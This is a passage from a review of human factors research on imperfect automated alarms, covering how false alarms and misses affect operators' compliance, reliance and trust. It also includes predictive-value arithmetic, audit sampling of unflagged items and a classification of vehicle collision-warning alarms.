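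Students with the aid prone to false alarms detected faults less accurately than students with the miss-prone aid, and took more than four times as long to respond to a true alarm. They also did worse on both measures than students with no aid. Misses had no such effect on compliance, since students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms as fast as those with the perfect aid.

Before any alarm, students with the alarm-prone aid tracked the target much less accurately than students with the perfect aid. They also tracked less accurately than students with the miss-prone aid, but that difference was not statistically significant. These tracking results are harder to explain, because the alarm-prone aid never missed a fault and so gave students no reason to watch the gauge until the alarm sounded.

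### How far the result can be trusted

The paper reports how often students agreed with each aid, which allows a rough count of their mistakes. Over 80 trials, students with the alarm-prone aid overlooked about 3 of the 40 faults and reported about 12 that did not exist. Students with the miss-prone aid overlooked about 2 and reported about 7 nonexistent faults. Students with the alarm-prone aid made more mistakes of both kinds, so they did worse however the two are weighted.

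Most of the extra mistakes were needless reports, which the cry-wolf effect does not explain. Students who had learned to ignore alarms should have overlooked many more true faults, but students with the false-alarm-prone aid overlooked only about one more than those with the miss-prone aid. They rejected about two-thirds of the false alarms and responded slowly to true ones, which suggests that they checked alarms before acting on them.

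The groups were small. Three had eight students each, and the miss-prone group had seven because the researchers dropped one student for very poor tracking. Dropping that student lowered the group's average tracking error, which favoured the claim. Judging by the reported t-values, the true difference in d′ could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.0, and tracking error with the miss-prone aid could be anywhere from about 160 lower to about 40 higher.

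Both imperfect aids were far worse at the task than the students, with a d′ of about 1.4 each (using the paper's correction for perfect scores), compared with 3.03 for students working alone. Neither aid made fault detection more accurate, so the experiment ranks two aids that a designer would probably reject.

The alarm-prone aid also sounded far more often, in 72 of the 80 trials compared with 8 for the miss-prone aid. Students with the miss-prone aid were therefore working almost unaided and knew it, and they caught 95% of the faults it missed. People catch a much smaller share of missed faults when misses are rare. In the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, students caught only about a third of the faults that the most reliable alarm missed. Results from an aid that misses a fault in 40% of trials are therefore weak evidence about the harm that a rare, unexpected miss can do.

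### Why false alarms might reduce reliance

Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations for the poor tracking while the alarm was silent. One is that frequent alarms distracted students from their other work. The timing counts against this, because the researchers measured tracking before the alarm in each trial, and the previous alarm had sounded at least 18 seconds before the trial began.

Students may instead have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm. The ideal value and permitted deviation changed at the start of every trial, an alarm followed in nine trials out of ten, and 44% of the alarms were false. Anyone who meant to check the alarm had to read the new numbers and could save time by reading them before it sounded, whereas students with the perfect aid never needed to read them.

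Dixon and colleagues doubt that students with the alarm-prone aid looked at the gauge more often to prepare for checking alarms, because these students were slow to respond. But they might have been slower still without preparation. If they were preparing, the extra looks were part of checking alarms, not a sign that they distrusted the aid's silence. Preparation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because students with no aid had to read the gauge in every trial and apparently still tracked better.

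The remaining suggestion is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, and so lower people's trust in the system as a whole.

If a system makes both kinds of error, operators can also have a rational reason to rely less on its silence after false alarms, or to comply less with its alarms after misses. Either error can then lower both the proportion of alarms that are correct (PPV) and the proportion of silences that are correct (NPV). This report calls these crossed effects, because each error changes the behaviour that theory links to the other.

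For example, when a system misses more events, it gives fewer true alarms, so the same number of false alarms makes up a larger share of all alarms. The table shows the effect of doubling each error, first when 500 of 1,000 cases contain an event and then when only ten do.

| Events per 1,000 cases | False alarms | Misses | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 200 | 100 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
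| 500 | 100 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 50 | 2 | 0.138 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 100 | 2 | 0.074 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 50 | 4 | 0.107 | 0.996 |

When events and non-events are equally common, false alarms affect NPV as much as misses affect PPV. When events are rare, doubling the false alarms barely changes NPV, while doubling the misses lowers PPV by more than a fifth. A rational operator facing rare events should therefore let misses affect compliance more than false alarms affect reliance, which is the reverse of what Dixon and colleagues found. The arithmetic cannot explain their result, because their alarm-prone aid made no misses, so its NPV was always 1.

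Wiczorek and colleagues ran a cleaner test with blurred grids of digits, where every cue could be wrong. For two groups of students, they held NPV at 0.9 and set PPV at either 0.75 or 0.95. Students with the lower PPV gave green cues no significant weight, although those cues were right nine times in ten. For two other groups, the researchers held PPV at 0.9 and varied NPV over the same range, but the change in NPV had no significant effect on compliance. With about 15 students in each group, they could have overlooked a small effect. Still, the result supports the view that false alarms affect both behaviours, and a change in NPV cannot explain the effect on green cues because NPV was the same in the first two groups.

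In Manzey and colleagues' chemical plant experiment, by contrast, reliance followed negative predictive value (NPV), the share of green lights that were correct. Students for whom 90% of alarms were false left every green light unchecked, and 98% of those lights were correct.

The time or effort needed to act on distrust may explain the difference. A check in the chemical plant took eight seconds away from other work. Students judging the blurred grids had the image in front of them and could disregard a green cue without losing anything. The gauge in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues was on the same screen as the tracking task, so a glance at it took little time. False alarms may make people generally wary of a system, but people may act on that wariness during silence only when doing so takes little time or effort. No experiment has yet varied both the effort of checking and the number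 of false alarms while holding NPV constant, so this remains a conjecture.

### One kind of trust or several

Crossed effects could mean that compliance and reliance both come from a single level of trust in the system. If so, the two would rise and fall together, and people would never comply less with one aid than with another yet rely on it more.

In *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation*, Rice (2009) asked people to search aerial photographs for weapons after an aid told them whether it had found one. The aid was between 55% and 100% reliable. False alarms reduced compliance a lot and reliance a little, while misses reduced reliance a lot and compliance a little. When two aids were equally reliable, people therefore complied less with the one prone to false alarms but relied on it more than on the one prone to misses, and a single level of trust cannot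 explain both results.

*Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Rice and Hunt, 2009) compared four models using a similar task, in which people looked for enemy targets. Only the model with more than one process fitted the results.

Compliance and reliance are therefore at least partly separate. But Rice found that false alarms also affected reliance and misses also affected compliance. This weakens the argument that false alarms are worse because they damage both behaviours while misses damage only one.

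Other experiments disagree about whether any asymmetry exists. Like Dixon and colleagues, Rice and McCarley (2011), in *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use*, found that false alarms affected both behaviours and misses only one, but the asymmetry shrank when the aid no longer presented its false alarms as explicit messages. At least part of the extra harm may therefore come from how an aid presents its judgements.

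Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, tried to replicate the finding that false alarms do more harm than misses, using a simulated baggage-screening task. They also tested whether people prefer an aid that shares their bias, by using points to make some participants inclined to report a target and others reluctant. Both groups reported targets faster with the miss-prone aid, but the study found no general difference between the effects of false alarms and misses on speed or accuracy.

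In the most recent of these experiments, *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid whose false alarms and misses were equally noticeable. The experiment also found a balanced pattern, with lower compliance when the aid was prone to false alarms and lower reliance when it was prone to misses, as Meyer's original distinction predicts.

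### When an alarm-prone aid does better

Wickens and Colcombe found that more false alarms could help. When they lowered the threshold of their traffic alert, pilots' sensitivity (d′) to conflicts rose from 1.89 to 3.38, and their tracking error fell from 273.7 to 244.7. With the two-level alert, both compliance and reliance increased, judging by how quickly pilots responded to the conflicts the alert caught and to those it missed.

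The improvement in detection is suspiciously large. The alert was only slightly more sensitive at the lower threshold, yet the d′ of pilots who received it as a colour change rose from 1.37 to 3.34. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that false alarms made pilots respond later, when a conflict was easier to judge, but response times did not differ significantly overall, and they acknowledge that the improvement is still unexplained. The two thresholds were also tested in separate experiments with 12 pilots each, so some of the difference may come from the pilots rather than the alert.

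The improvement in tracking is less certain than the paper suggests. It reports a p-value of 0.05, but for two groups of 12 the same F-value gives about 0.09 on an ordinary two-sided test. The experiments first appeared in a dissertation, Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids Into a Multi-Task Situations*, which includes eye-tracking results. Pilots did not spend more time looking at the tracking task when the alert missed fewer conflicts, as they should have done if greater reliance had freed their attention. (In the abstract, Colcombe writes that higher false-alarm rates led to higher tracking error, but the comparison between these two experiments shows the opposite.)

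Even if the benefits were smaller than they appear, the predictive values may explain why the extra false alarms did little harm. By the paper's counts, PPV fell only from 0.78 to 0.72, while NPV rose from 0.71 to 0.82. Based on the slopes in Schuler's meta-analysis, unchecked compliance would fall by about 4 percentage points and unchecked reliance would rise by about 10. By contrast, the alarm-prone aid in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues had a PPV of 0.56 and no advantage in sensitivity or overall accuracy to offset its false alarms.

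The balance between false alarms and misses may hardly matter if checking is easy. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton (2014) gave each of 60 students one of four aids with the same sensitivity (d′ = 2.32). The strictest aid caught 67% of events with a false-alarm rate of 3%, and the most lenient caught 91% with a rate of 15%. Students earned three points a second for following a moving drill with the mouse. They could also switch to a hidden window to see whether a cart was full, and earned 100 points for responding when it was.

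Whichever aid they used, students answered at least 94% of alarms on average and looked at the cart unprompted about equally often. A two-second look lost them only about six points, so they had little reason to adjust to the aid's errors. Zuniga and colleagues give much the same explanation. The false-alarm rates were also too low to show what happens when most alarms are false.

Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their result to systems that monitor for very rare events. In their experiments, more than half of the aircraft were on a conflicting course. If only one in 100 were, an alert with the same hit and false-alarm rates would be right about 3% of the time at the higher threshold and 2% at the lower one. Lowering the threshold would still catch more conflicts, but pilots would have to sort through about 51 false alarms for each true one, instead of about 37. An experiment with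 alerts that were right 70% of the time can't show whether pilots would keep doing so.

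## Why false alarms are noticed and misses often are not

A false alarm interrupts the operator, who usually finds out it was false by responding. A miss produces no alert, so at the time it looks the same as a correct silence. The operator may learn of it much later, by accident, or never. Some of the disagreement about whether false alarms do more harm than misses could therefore come from differences in how easily people noticed each error. If people react more strongly to false alarms only because they notice more of them, they should react equally strongly to both errors when both are equally easy to see.

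This pattern has exceptions. A miss is obvious when a collision warning fails to sound before a crash, and a driver who brakes after a warning may never know whether it was false. Misses are hardest to notice when the event leaves no immediate trace, as with a small tumour on a scan or a faulty part that passes inspection.

### What reviewers can learn from flagged items

Suppose a system screens 10,000 items, 100 of which are bad. It flags 80% of the bad items and 5% of the good ones, and reviewers open only the flagged items.

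| | Bad | Good | Total | What reviewers find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 | Whether each flag was correct |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 | Nothing |

The PPV is 0.14, and reviewers can estimate it from experience. After 50 flags they will have seen about seven true ones, and their estimate will usually be between 0.04 and 0.24. After reviewing all 575 flags, they will know it exactly.

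The NPV is 0.998, but reviewers have no information about it. They can't work out the hit rate either, because they don't know how many bad items there were. They have seen only the bad items that the system flagged, so a hit rate calculated from their records would be 100%. The records would look the same if the system had missed 200 items instead of 20.

Operators who never find out what happened after an alarm stayed silent can't estimate from experience how often silence is correct (the negative predictive value). Manzey and colleagues' view that operators can estimate both predictive values this way is plausible for the students in their study, who practised with feedback.

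Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting acute heart problems from electrocardiograms, explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients get a definitive test. Clinicians choose those patients partly based on their characteristics and the available resources, so the patients with known outcomes are not a random sample. The paper also cites evidence that uneven testing biases the data used to train new models. If a developer retrains a detector only on reviewed items, the next version could therefore miss the same kinds of events.

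### Making both errors equally visible

Wiczorek and colleagues designed their 2012 experiment partly to test whether visibility explains the asymmetry. A red or green cue appeared before every blurred grid, so a miss was a wrong green cue rather than no signal. After each decision, the screen showed the student whether the decision was correct.

The table gives the approximate number of errors a student saw per 100 cued images. The counts follow from the predictive values, given that half the images contained a target.

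| System | PPV | NPV | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many false alarms | 0.75 | 0.90 | 15 | 4 | 81% |
| Few false alarms | 0.95 | 0.90 | 2 | 5 | 92% |
| Many misses | 0.90 | 0.75 | 4 | 15 | 81% |
| Few misses | 0.90 | 0.95 | 5 | 2 | 92% |

Many false alarms measurably weakened reliance, but many misses did not measurably weaken compliance. If visibility were the whole explanation, the two effects should have been equally large.

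The extra false alarms lowered the system's overall accuracy from 92% to 81%. The extra misses lowered it by the same amount but had no measurable effect on compliance, so the drop in accuracy alone may not explain how the students reacted to the false alarms. Reliance therefore seems easier to disrupt than compliance. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people fear causing a miss, so any doubt about the system makes them stop relying on its all-clears. They also leave open the possibility that people pay more attention to what happens after a red cue, even when the screen shows both errors equally prominently.

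Students did not learn to use the cues well, even though they saw every error. With the two less accurate systems, their sensitivity (d′) in the last block was 1.46, barely above the 1.41 they had just scored without cues. They would have reached 1.93 by following the cues without looking at the images.

A fuller article from 2014 covers the same 60 students, so it is not an independent replication, but it adds response times and confidence ratings. With few false alarms, students gave correct "no target" answers 0.94 seconds faster after a green cue than unaided. With many false alarms, the gain was 0.42 seconds. The article describes the smaller gain as practically no reliance, but it is about 2.6 standard errors above zero, so these students may have made some use of green cues. Practice may also explain some of the gain, because each block with cues followed one without. Neither predictive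 value affected confidence ratings.

### A more balanced result with drones

Jackson and colleagues also made the two errors equally noticeable in their drone experiment. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025), a talk by one of the researchers, lists four versions of the aid. One was always right, and the other three were right 70% of the time. Of those three, one was prone to false alarms and another to misses.

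Trust ratings fell by similar amounts whether the aid's errors were false alarms or misses, and rose during the experiment only with the perfect aid. Participants' behaviour still depended on the type of error.

In both experiments, false alarms reduced compliance more than misses did, and neither experiment supports the idea that compliance and reliance simply rise and fall together. Both also suggest that reliance is fragile. According to Yamani, reliance was lower than compliance when the aid was 70% reliable.

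The two experiments seem to conflict over what reduces reliance because they made different comparisons. Wiczorek and colleagues compared many false alarms with few in the blurred-grid task, holding NPV constant, and found that false alarms were enough to remove reliance. In the drone task, Jackson and colleagues compared false alarms with misses, and people relied more on the alarm-prone aid than on the miss-prone one. False alarms could have reduced reliance in both tasks if misses reduced it even more in the drone task.

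The studies also use different measures. Yamani defines compliance as how often people agreed with the aid when it gave a signal, and reliance as how often they agreed when it did not. If people can judge the situation for themselves, they will correctly disagree more often with a miss-prone aid when it is silent and with a false-alarm-prone aid when it gives an alarm. Agreement rates would then show a balanced pattern even if people ignored the aid. The blurred-grid experiment is less open to this problem because it compared students' thresholds with and without cues.

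Results from other experiments are also mixed. Bartlett and McCarley found no general difference, but they cite earlier work in which people used aids prone to false alarms less, even when the two errors looked alike.

How people respond to an alerting system depends on the consequences they expect from an error as well as on whether they notice it. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, describing the task as cancer screening increased second looks more after "no target" cues than after "target" cues, although the description should not have made misses or false alarms easier to notice.

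### Errors on easy cases

An operator can recognise an error without feedback when the right answer is obvious. If an aid fails to report a target in plain view, the miss is as easy to spot as a false alarm.

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested how people react to an automated aid's errors in two target-detection experiments. In one, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the other, it made either misses or false alarms, on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult trials. People who saw the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, where they most needed help. They also became more willing to report targets and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

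This supports the idea that an obvious miss can damage trust as much as an obvious false alarm. However, visibility may not be the only reason that errors on easy cases reduce trust. Someone who sees an aid fail at a simple case may also conclude that it can't manage a hard one. That would be reasonable for a human colleague but can be wrong for a machine, because different cases may be difficult for a machine than for a person.

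### Noticing that a system has become worse

Even when people check every output, they can take a long time to notice a decline in reliability. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. After learning how reliable the aid was, participants checked each of its outputs over 100 trials and pressed a button if they thought it had become less reliable.

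The table gives the probability that a typical participant had reported a decline by the end, calculated from the paper's fitted model.

| Actual decline | Aid initially 75% reliable | Aid initially 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 percentage points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 percentage points | 91% | 94% |

After 20 trials, the probability was about 14% for either aid, even when the decline was 10 points. By the end, people whose aid had started out better were slower to report a small decline but also made fewer mistaken reports. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good early record leads people to dismiss the first extra errors as chance.

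Their model combines false alarms and misses, so it can't be used to tell whether one kind of decline is harder to notice. But these participants saw every error, unlike the reviewers in the earlier example. If the hit rate of the reviewers' system fell from 80% to 60%, they would see 60 true flags instead of 80 and no other change. They could easily conclude that fewer bad items had arrived.

### How much visibility explains

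Visibility probably explains only part of the asymmetry found in laboratories. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, which started the debate, the screen also showed students after each trial whether they had responded correctly, so they could discover misses, although a spoken false alarm may still have made a stronger impression. The asymmetry also persisted when Wiczorek and colleagues gave both errors an explicit cue. The balanced result with drones is evidence on the other side, but it depends partly on how the researchers measured agreement.

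Whether an error is visible probably matters much more at work, where no message appears after each case. Operators may complain mostly about false alarms, and change their behaviour mostly because of them, even if they would react just as strongly to a miss they knew about. Their complaints are therefore poor evidence of which error is more common or more harmful.

### Sampling the silent cases

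An organisation can look for misses by auditing a random sample of the items its system did not flag. In the example with 10,000 items, an audit of 500 of the 9,425 unflagged items would find about one of the 20 misses on average, and would find none about a third of the time. If it found none, the system could still have missed as many as 55 items, at the 95% confidence level, for a hit rate of only 59%.

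The audit also cannot reliably distinguish a good system from a much worse one. If the system missed 40 items instead of 20, auditors checking 500 items would find one miss or none more than a third of the time. They would have to open about 4,700 items, eight times as many as the system flagged, to find ten of the original 20 misses on average.

Auditors have to weight what they find, because they check only a small share of the silent items, while reviewers check every flagged one. Each audited item in the example represents about 19 silent items. If the audit finds one miss, the best estimate is 19 misses in total and a hit rate of 81% (80 out of 99). Counting it as only one miss would give a hit rate of 99% (80 out of 81). *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a system for sorting content before human review, uses the same kind of correction, weighting each audited item by the inverse of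 its probability of selection.

Audits can find more misses if they concentrate on items that the system almost flagged. Suppose the 1,000 silent items closest to the threshold contain 12 of the 20 misses. Auditing 400 of these and 100 of the other 8,425 would find about five misses, compared with about one if all 500 were chosen at random. But each audited item from the larger group represents about 84 items, so a single miss found there would raise the estimated total by about 84. *PinSieve* limits such large weights, which makes the estimate steadier but can make it too low.

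Audit results could also help operators decide how far to rely on the absence of an alert, if they receive the results as a rate. A vivid account of a single miss might instead lead reviewers to open unflagged items at random, and in the example they would have to open about 471 to find one bad item.

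## Whether trust explains how operators respond

A common assumption about alarm use is that a system's errors change the operator's trust, and that this change in trust then changes what the operator does. If false alarms do reduce compliance by reducing trust, anything that restores trust, such as reassurance from a manager, should also restore compliance. But if operators learn how often an alarm is right and weigh that against the time and effort of answering it, reassurance may raise their trust ratings without changing their behaviour.

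### How researchers test the chain

The usual test is a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of one variable on another into a part that passes through a third variable and a part that does not. For alarms, it needs three estimates:

- a: how much trust changes with the alarm's reliability
- b: how much behaviour changes with trust, among people with equally reliable alarms
- c′: how much behaviour changes with reliability, among people with equal trust

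The part of the effect that passes through trust is a × b. If the relationships are linear, the total effect is c′ + a × b.

Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) ran this test on 56 people in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* These were apparently the same people as in the first chemical-plant experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which no one could check the alarms. Participants estimated the alarm's PPV after practising, and rated their trust in its alarms before the block in which the researchers measured their responses. Response rate correlated with perceived PPV at 0.65 and with trust at 0.35. Perceived PPV and trust correlated at 0.30.

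In standardised units, these correlations give an a of 0.30, a b of 0.17 and a c′ of 0.60. The effect through trust is therefore 0.30 × 0.17 = 0.05, about 8% of the total effect of 0.65. Wiczorek and Manzey found no significant mediation. People who trusted the alarms answered more of them, but mainly because they also thought the alarms were more often right.

Trust was lowest when half the alarms were true. It was higher when only one in ten was true, although people in that group answered the fewest alarms. A linear analysis can't capture this U-shaped pattern. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that participants were rating how predictable the alarm was, since an alarm that is nearly always wrong is easy to predict. Trust in this sense can't explain why people answered fewer alarms at a PPV of 0.1 than at 0.5, because trust was higher at 0.1.

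Even a clear path from trust to behaviour would not prove that trust caused the behaviour. Researchers can randomly assign people to a good or a bad alarm, but they usually can't assign them a level of trust, so some other trait may affect both trust ratings and behaviour. If people rate their trust after they act, their behaviour may also have influenced the ratings. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, describes an early suggestion by Sheridan that depending on automation raises trust, because people want to trust what they depend on.

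A single trust rating per session also can't show whether trust changed before behaviour did. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), 56 students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions, using an aid that recommended a direction. They followed 81% of recommendations on the easiest problems, where the aid made no errors, and 64% on the hardest, where it was wrong 41% of the time. Pharmer and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of trust caused by the aid's errors. But each student rated trust only once, at the end, so there are no separate ratings for easy and hard problems. The students may simply have recognised some of the bad advice.

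### Trust after false alarms and after misses

Chancey's thesis, *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, reports that several studies that took account of the order of events had failed to confirm that a system's characteristics affect trust, which in turn affects behaviour. In an experiment from the thesis, 44 participants flew a simulated aircraft while responding to a signalling system that was 90% or 60% reliable. They rated their trust halfway through. Trust explained part of the effect of reliability on how often people agreed with the system, but not its effect on how fast they reacted. Trust explained none of the effect of error type (whether the system was prone to false alarms or to misses).

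In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017) then doubled the sample to 88 and added a comparison between high and low risk. Each participant used the signalling system at both levels of reliability but encountered only one type of error and one level of risk. They measured trust on the three bases that Lee and See had proposed: performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it).

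Chancey and colleagues argue that trust can affect behaviour only if the operator faces a salient choice, with some risk, about whether to depend on the system. An alarm presents such a choice because the operator has to answer or ignore it, but nothing prompts a decision when the system is silent. Trust should therefore explain why false alarms reduce compliance, but not why misses reduce reliance.

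| Path tested | Result |
|---|---|
| False alarms → compliance | Effect found |
| False alarms → reliance | No overall effect |
| Misses → reliance | Effect found |
| Misses → compliance | No effect |
| False alarms → trust → compliance | Trust carried the effect |
| Misses → trust → reliance | Evidence favoured no mediation |
| False alarms → purpose-based trust → compliance | High-risk group only |
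| False alarms → process-based trust → reliance | High-risk group only |

The first four results show the separation that Meyer's theory predicts, and the next two support the argument about trust. For misses, the researchers used a Bayesian analysis, which can weigh the evidence that a path is absent, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to detect the path.

The last result is harder to reconcile with the argument, because if silence offers no salient choice, false alarms should not have affected reliance through trust. It is also surprising because false alarms had no overall effect on reliance. Both findings can be true if false alarms also had an opposite, direct effect on reliance that cancelled the effect through trust, or if an effect confined to half the participants was too weak to show in the whole sample.

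The contrast between the risk groups is also uncertain because, with about 44 people in each, a path could easily reach significance in one group but not the other even if the true difference was small.

Chancey's dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), appears to describe the same experiment and adds an analysis in which one basis of trust leads to the next. False alarms affected both compliance and reliance through this sequence, starting with performance. People may first notice that the system is often wrong, and then think less of how it works and what it is for. Misses did not affect reliance through any of the three bases of trust. The order of the sequence is based largely on theory, since all three ratings come from the same questionnaire.

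Chancey and colleagues conclude that compliance and reliance do not reflect two types of trust. This contradicts Rice and Hunt's interpretation of their results, but not the results themselves. Explaining those results requires more than one process, but the second need not be a kind of trust. When a system misses events, operators may watch the raw data more closely simply because checking is more worthwhile.

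### When ratings and behaviour come apart

In Pharmer and colleagues' first experiment, with 72 students, the correlation between trust and compliance was 0.45. Squaring this gives 0.20, so differences in trust accounted for about a fifth of the variation in compliance.

With 72 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.62. The sample may also have been smaller, because the paper describes another correlation, of 0.36, as non-significant, and with 72 people it would have been clearly significant. Measurement error also weakens correlations. If the trust rating had a reliability of 0.7 and the compliance measure 0.8, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.45. But students gave their ratings after the task, and remembering that they had followed the aid may have led some to rate it more favourably, which would strengthen the correlation.

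A wider review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), similarly found that the correlation between trust and dependence across people was quite low on average, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence as reliability improved. A designer who judged a better alarm by trust ratings would therefore tend to overestimate how much it had changed behaviour.

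However, correlations across people don't show whether trust affects each individual. Suppose everyone answers 5% more alarms for each extra point of trust, but some people answer nearly every alarm out of habit and others answer few. The correlation across the group could be close to zero, even though raising anyone's trust would lead that person to answer more alarms.

Experiments that change behaviour without changing trust are more informative. In their 2019 experiment, Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students sort products by the length of a bar, first alone and then with red and green cues. Alone, the students averaged a sensitivity (d′) of 1.79. Half then used a better aid (d′ = 2.6) and half a worse one (d′ = 1.05). Half of each group also learned after every decision whether it had been right. The table gives the averages for the better aid.

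| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance (shift in threshold) | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Reliance (shift in threshold) | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Sensitivity of student and aid together (d′) | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Trust in the aid (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Confidence in decisions (1 to 5) | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Reliance was twice as high with feedback, but trust was almost the same. Trust may have been similar because all the students had practised with the aid and received feedback before this block, so they had already formed an opinion of it. Even so, something other than trust must have changed how they used the aid.

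Wiczorek and Meyer also tested the idea that people use an aid when they trust it more than themselves. Students with the worse aid trusted it less (2.5) than students on average trusted their own decisions (3.5). If the idea were right, they would have ignored the aid. They still gave it some weight, and their sensitivity fell to 1.6, lower than when they worked alone. Self-confidence after the unaided block did not predict compliance, reliance or accuracy. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that students treated the task as teamwork and tried to combine both opinions, regardless of which was better.

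In their study, trust after training correlated with reliance, at 0.31, but not with compliance, which seems to contradict Chancey and colleagues. The green cues may explain part of this, because a student who sees "Pass" on the screen faces a choice that an operator of a silent system does not. But the correlation also combines students who had the better aid with students who had the worse one. The better aid produced both more trust and more reliance, and a rough calculation from the group averages suggests that this alone would create a correlation of about 0.25. Among students with the same aid, trust may therefore explain little of the variation in reliance.

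In other experiments, changing the balance of errors did not change trust. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people to find mines in sonar images with an aid that drew a box around suspicious objects. The aid was right 83% of the time throughout, but its false-alarm rate was 12% in one block and 24% in another. Trust did not differ between the blocks, but people who did not know the false-alarm rate became more willing to report a mine when the rate was high.

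That shift could have happened without people changing how they treated each alarm. By the experiment's counts, the aid drew boxes on 45 of 100 images at the lower false-alarm rate and on 57 at the higher one. Someone who followed the same share of boxes at both rates would have reported more mines at the higher rate. The stable trust ratings are also reasonable, because the aid's overall accuracy did not change.

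A 2023 experiment at the same university gave 50 people advice from a detection aid and a supposed human teammate, whose recommendations actually came from the computer. For both groups, the aid made errors in about 30% of trials, but these were mostly false alarms for one group and mostly misses for the other. Trust in the aid fell over time by similar amounts in both groups. But people whose aid gave fewer false alarms trusted the teammate more and grew more confident in themselves. Participants received no feedback during the main task, so they may have been unable to tell which kind of error the aid was making. That can't explain the similar result from Jackson and colleagues, in whose study false alarms and misses were equally noticeable. Both kinds of error lowered trust similarly but had opposite effects on compliance and reliance.

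### Behaviour alone, or trust as one cause among several

In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) favour defining compliance and reliance purely as observable behaviour, without assuming a psychological cause such as trust. They note that people sometimes report high trust and still do a task by hand, while others report low trust and overuse a poor system, particularly when they are busy. They propose using physiological signals to study the decision just before the behaviour, because once an operator has ignored a true alarm it is too late to intervene.

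Other researchers treat trust as one cause of operators' responses, alongside workload, self-confidence and cost. Patton's three experiments support this approach. People used automation more when they trusted it more and themselves less, and their use also depended on how heavy their workload felt. Wiczorek and Meyer's findings on self-confidence were different, possibly because their cues appeared regardless, whereas Patton's participants could choose whether to use the automation. If so, trust and self-confidence matter most when the operator clearly has a choice, as Chancey and colleagues argue.

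Workload can also outweigh trust. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US Army aviators did several simulated flight tasks with automation available. Their trust ratings did not predict how much they used the automation, but they were more likely to accept a prompt to switch it on when their workload was higher. With so few aviators, the study could have failed to detect a moderate effect of trust, and accepting help with a task is different from answering an alarm that adds to the work.

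The two approaches make different predictions. If behaviour depends only on what operators know about the alarm and on the consequences of responding or not, including the time and effort involved, then adding trust ratings to these factors should not improve predictions of behaviour. Reassuring operators without changing these factors should not affect compliance, but a lighter workload or a quicker way to check alarms should, even if trust stays the same. If trust is a separate cause, operators who have the same information and face the same consequences should still respond differently depending on how much they trust the system, especially when the stakes are high and the evidence is unclear.

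The evidence so far suggests that trust plays a small role in compliance, and gives little reason to think that trust explains how misses affect reliance. Researchers could test this better by giving two groups the same alarms, error rates and costs, varying only what they hear about the system's makers, and measuring trust before each block of alarms. If the link between trust and responding is as weak as in Wiczorek and Manzey's data, they would need about 170 people for an 80% chance of detecting it, three times as many as took part in that experiment.

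## False and nuisance alarms in vehicle collision warnings

A forward-collision warning sounds when a car's software predicts that the car is about to hit something. It is a false alarm if, for example, sensor noise sets it off on an empty road. The driver looks for a cause, finds none, and learns only that the system can go off at any time. In a nuisance alarm, the system detects a real car that the driver has already dealt with. For example, the warning may sound as the car in front slows to turn right, after the driver has already eased off the accelerator.

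Neither alarm helps the driver avoid a crash. But the nuisance alarm shows that the system can detect a slowing car, and it gives the driver an idea of what will set off the next alarm.

Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, use this difference to classify alarms. They ask whether the designer meant the system to sound in that situation, whether the driver can tell why it sounded, and whether it was useful. The answers give eight kinds of alarm, including these four:

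| Kind of alarm | Designer intended it | Driver can see why | Useful | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes | Yes | Yes | A hazard the driver might not have avoided |
| Nuisance | Yes | Yes | No | A car ahead that the driver has already slowed for |
| Inadvertent | No | Yes | No | A roadside object on a bend |
| False | No | No | No | Sensor noise |

(Lees and Lee call the alarm in the second row "unnecessary" and use "nuisance" for the one in the third.)

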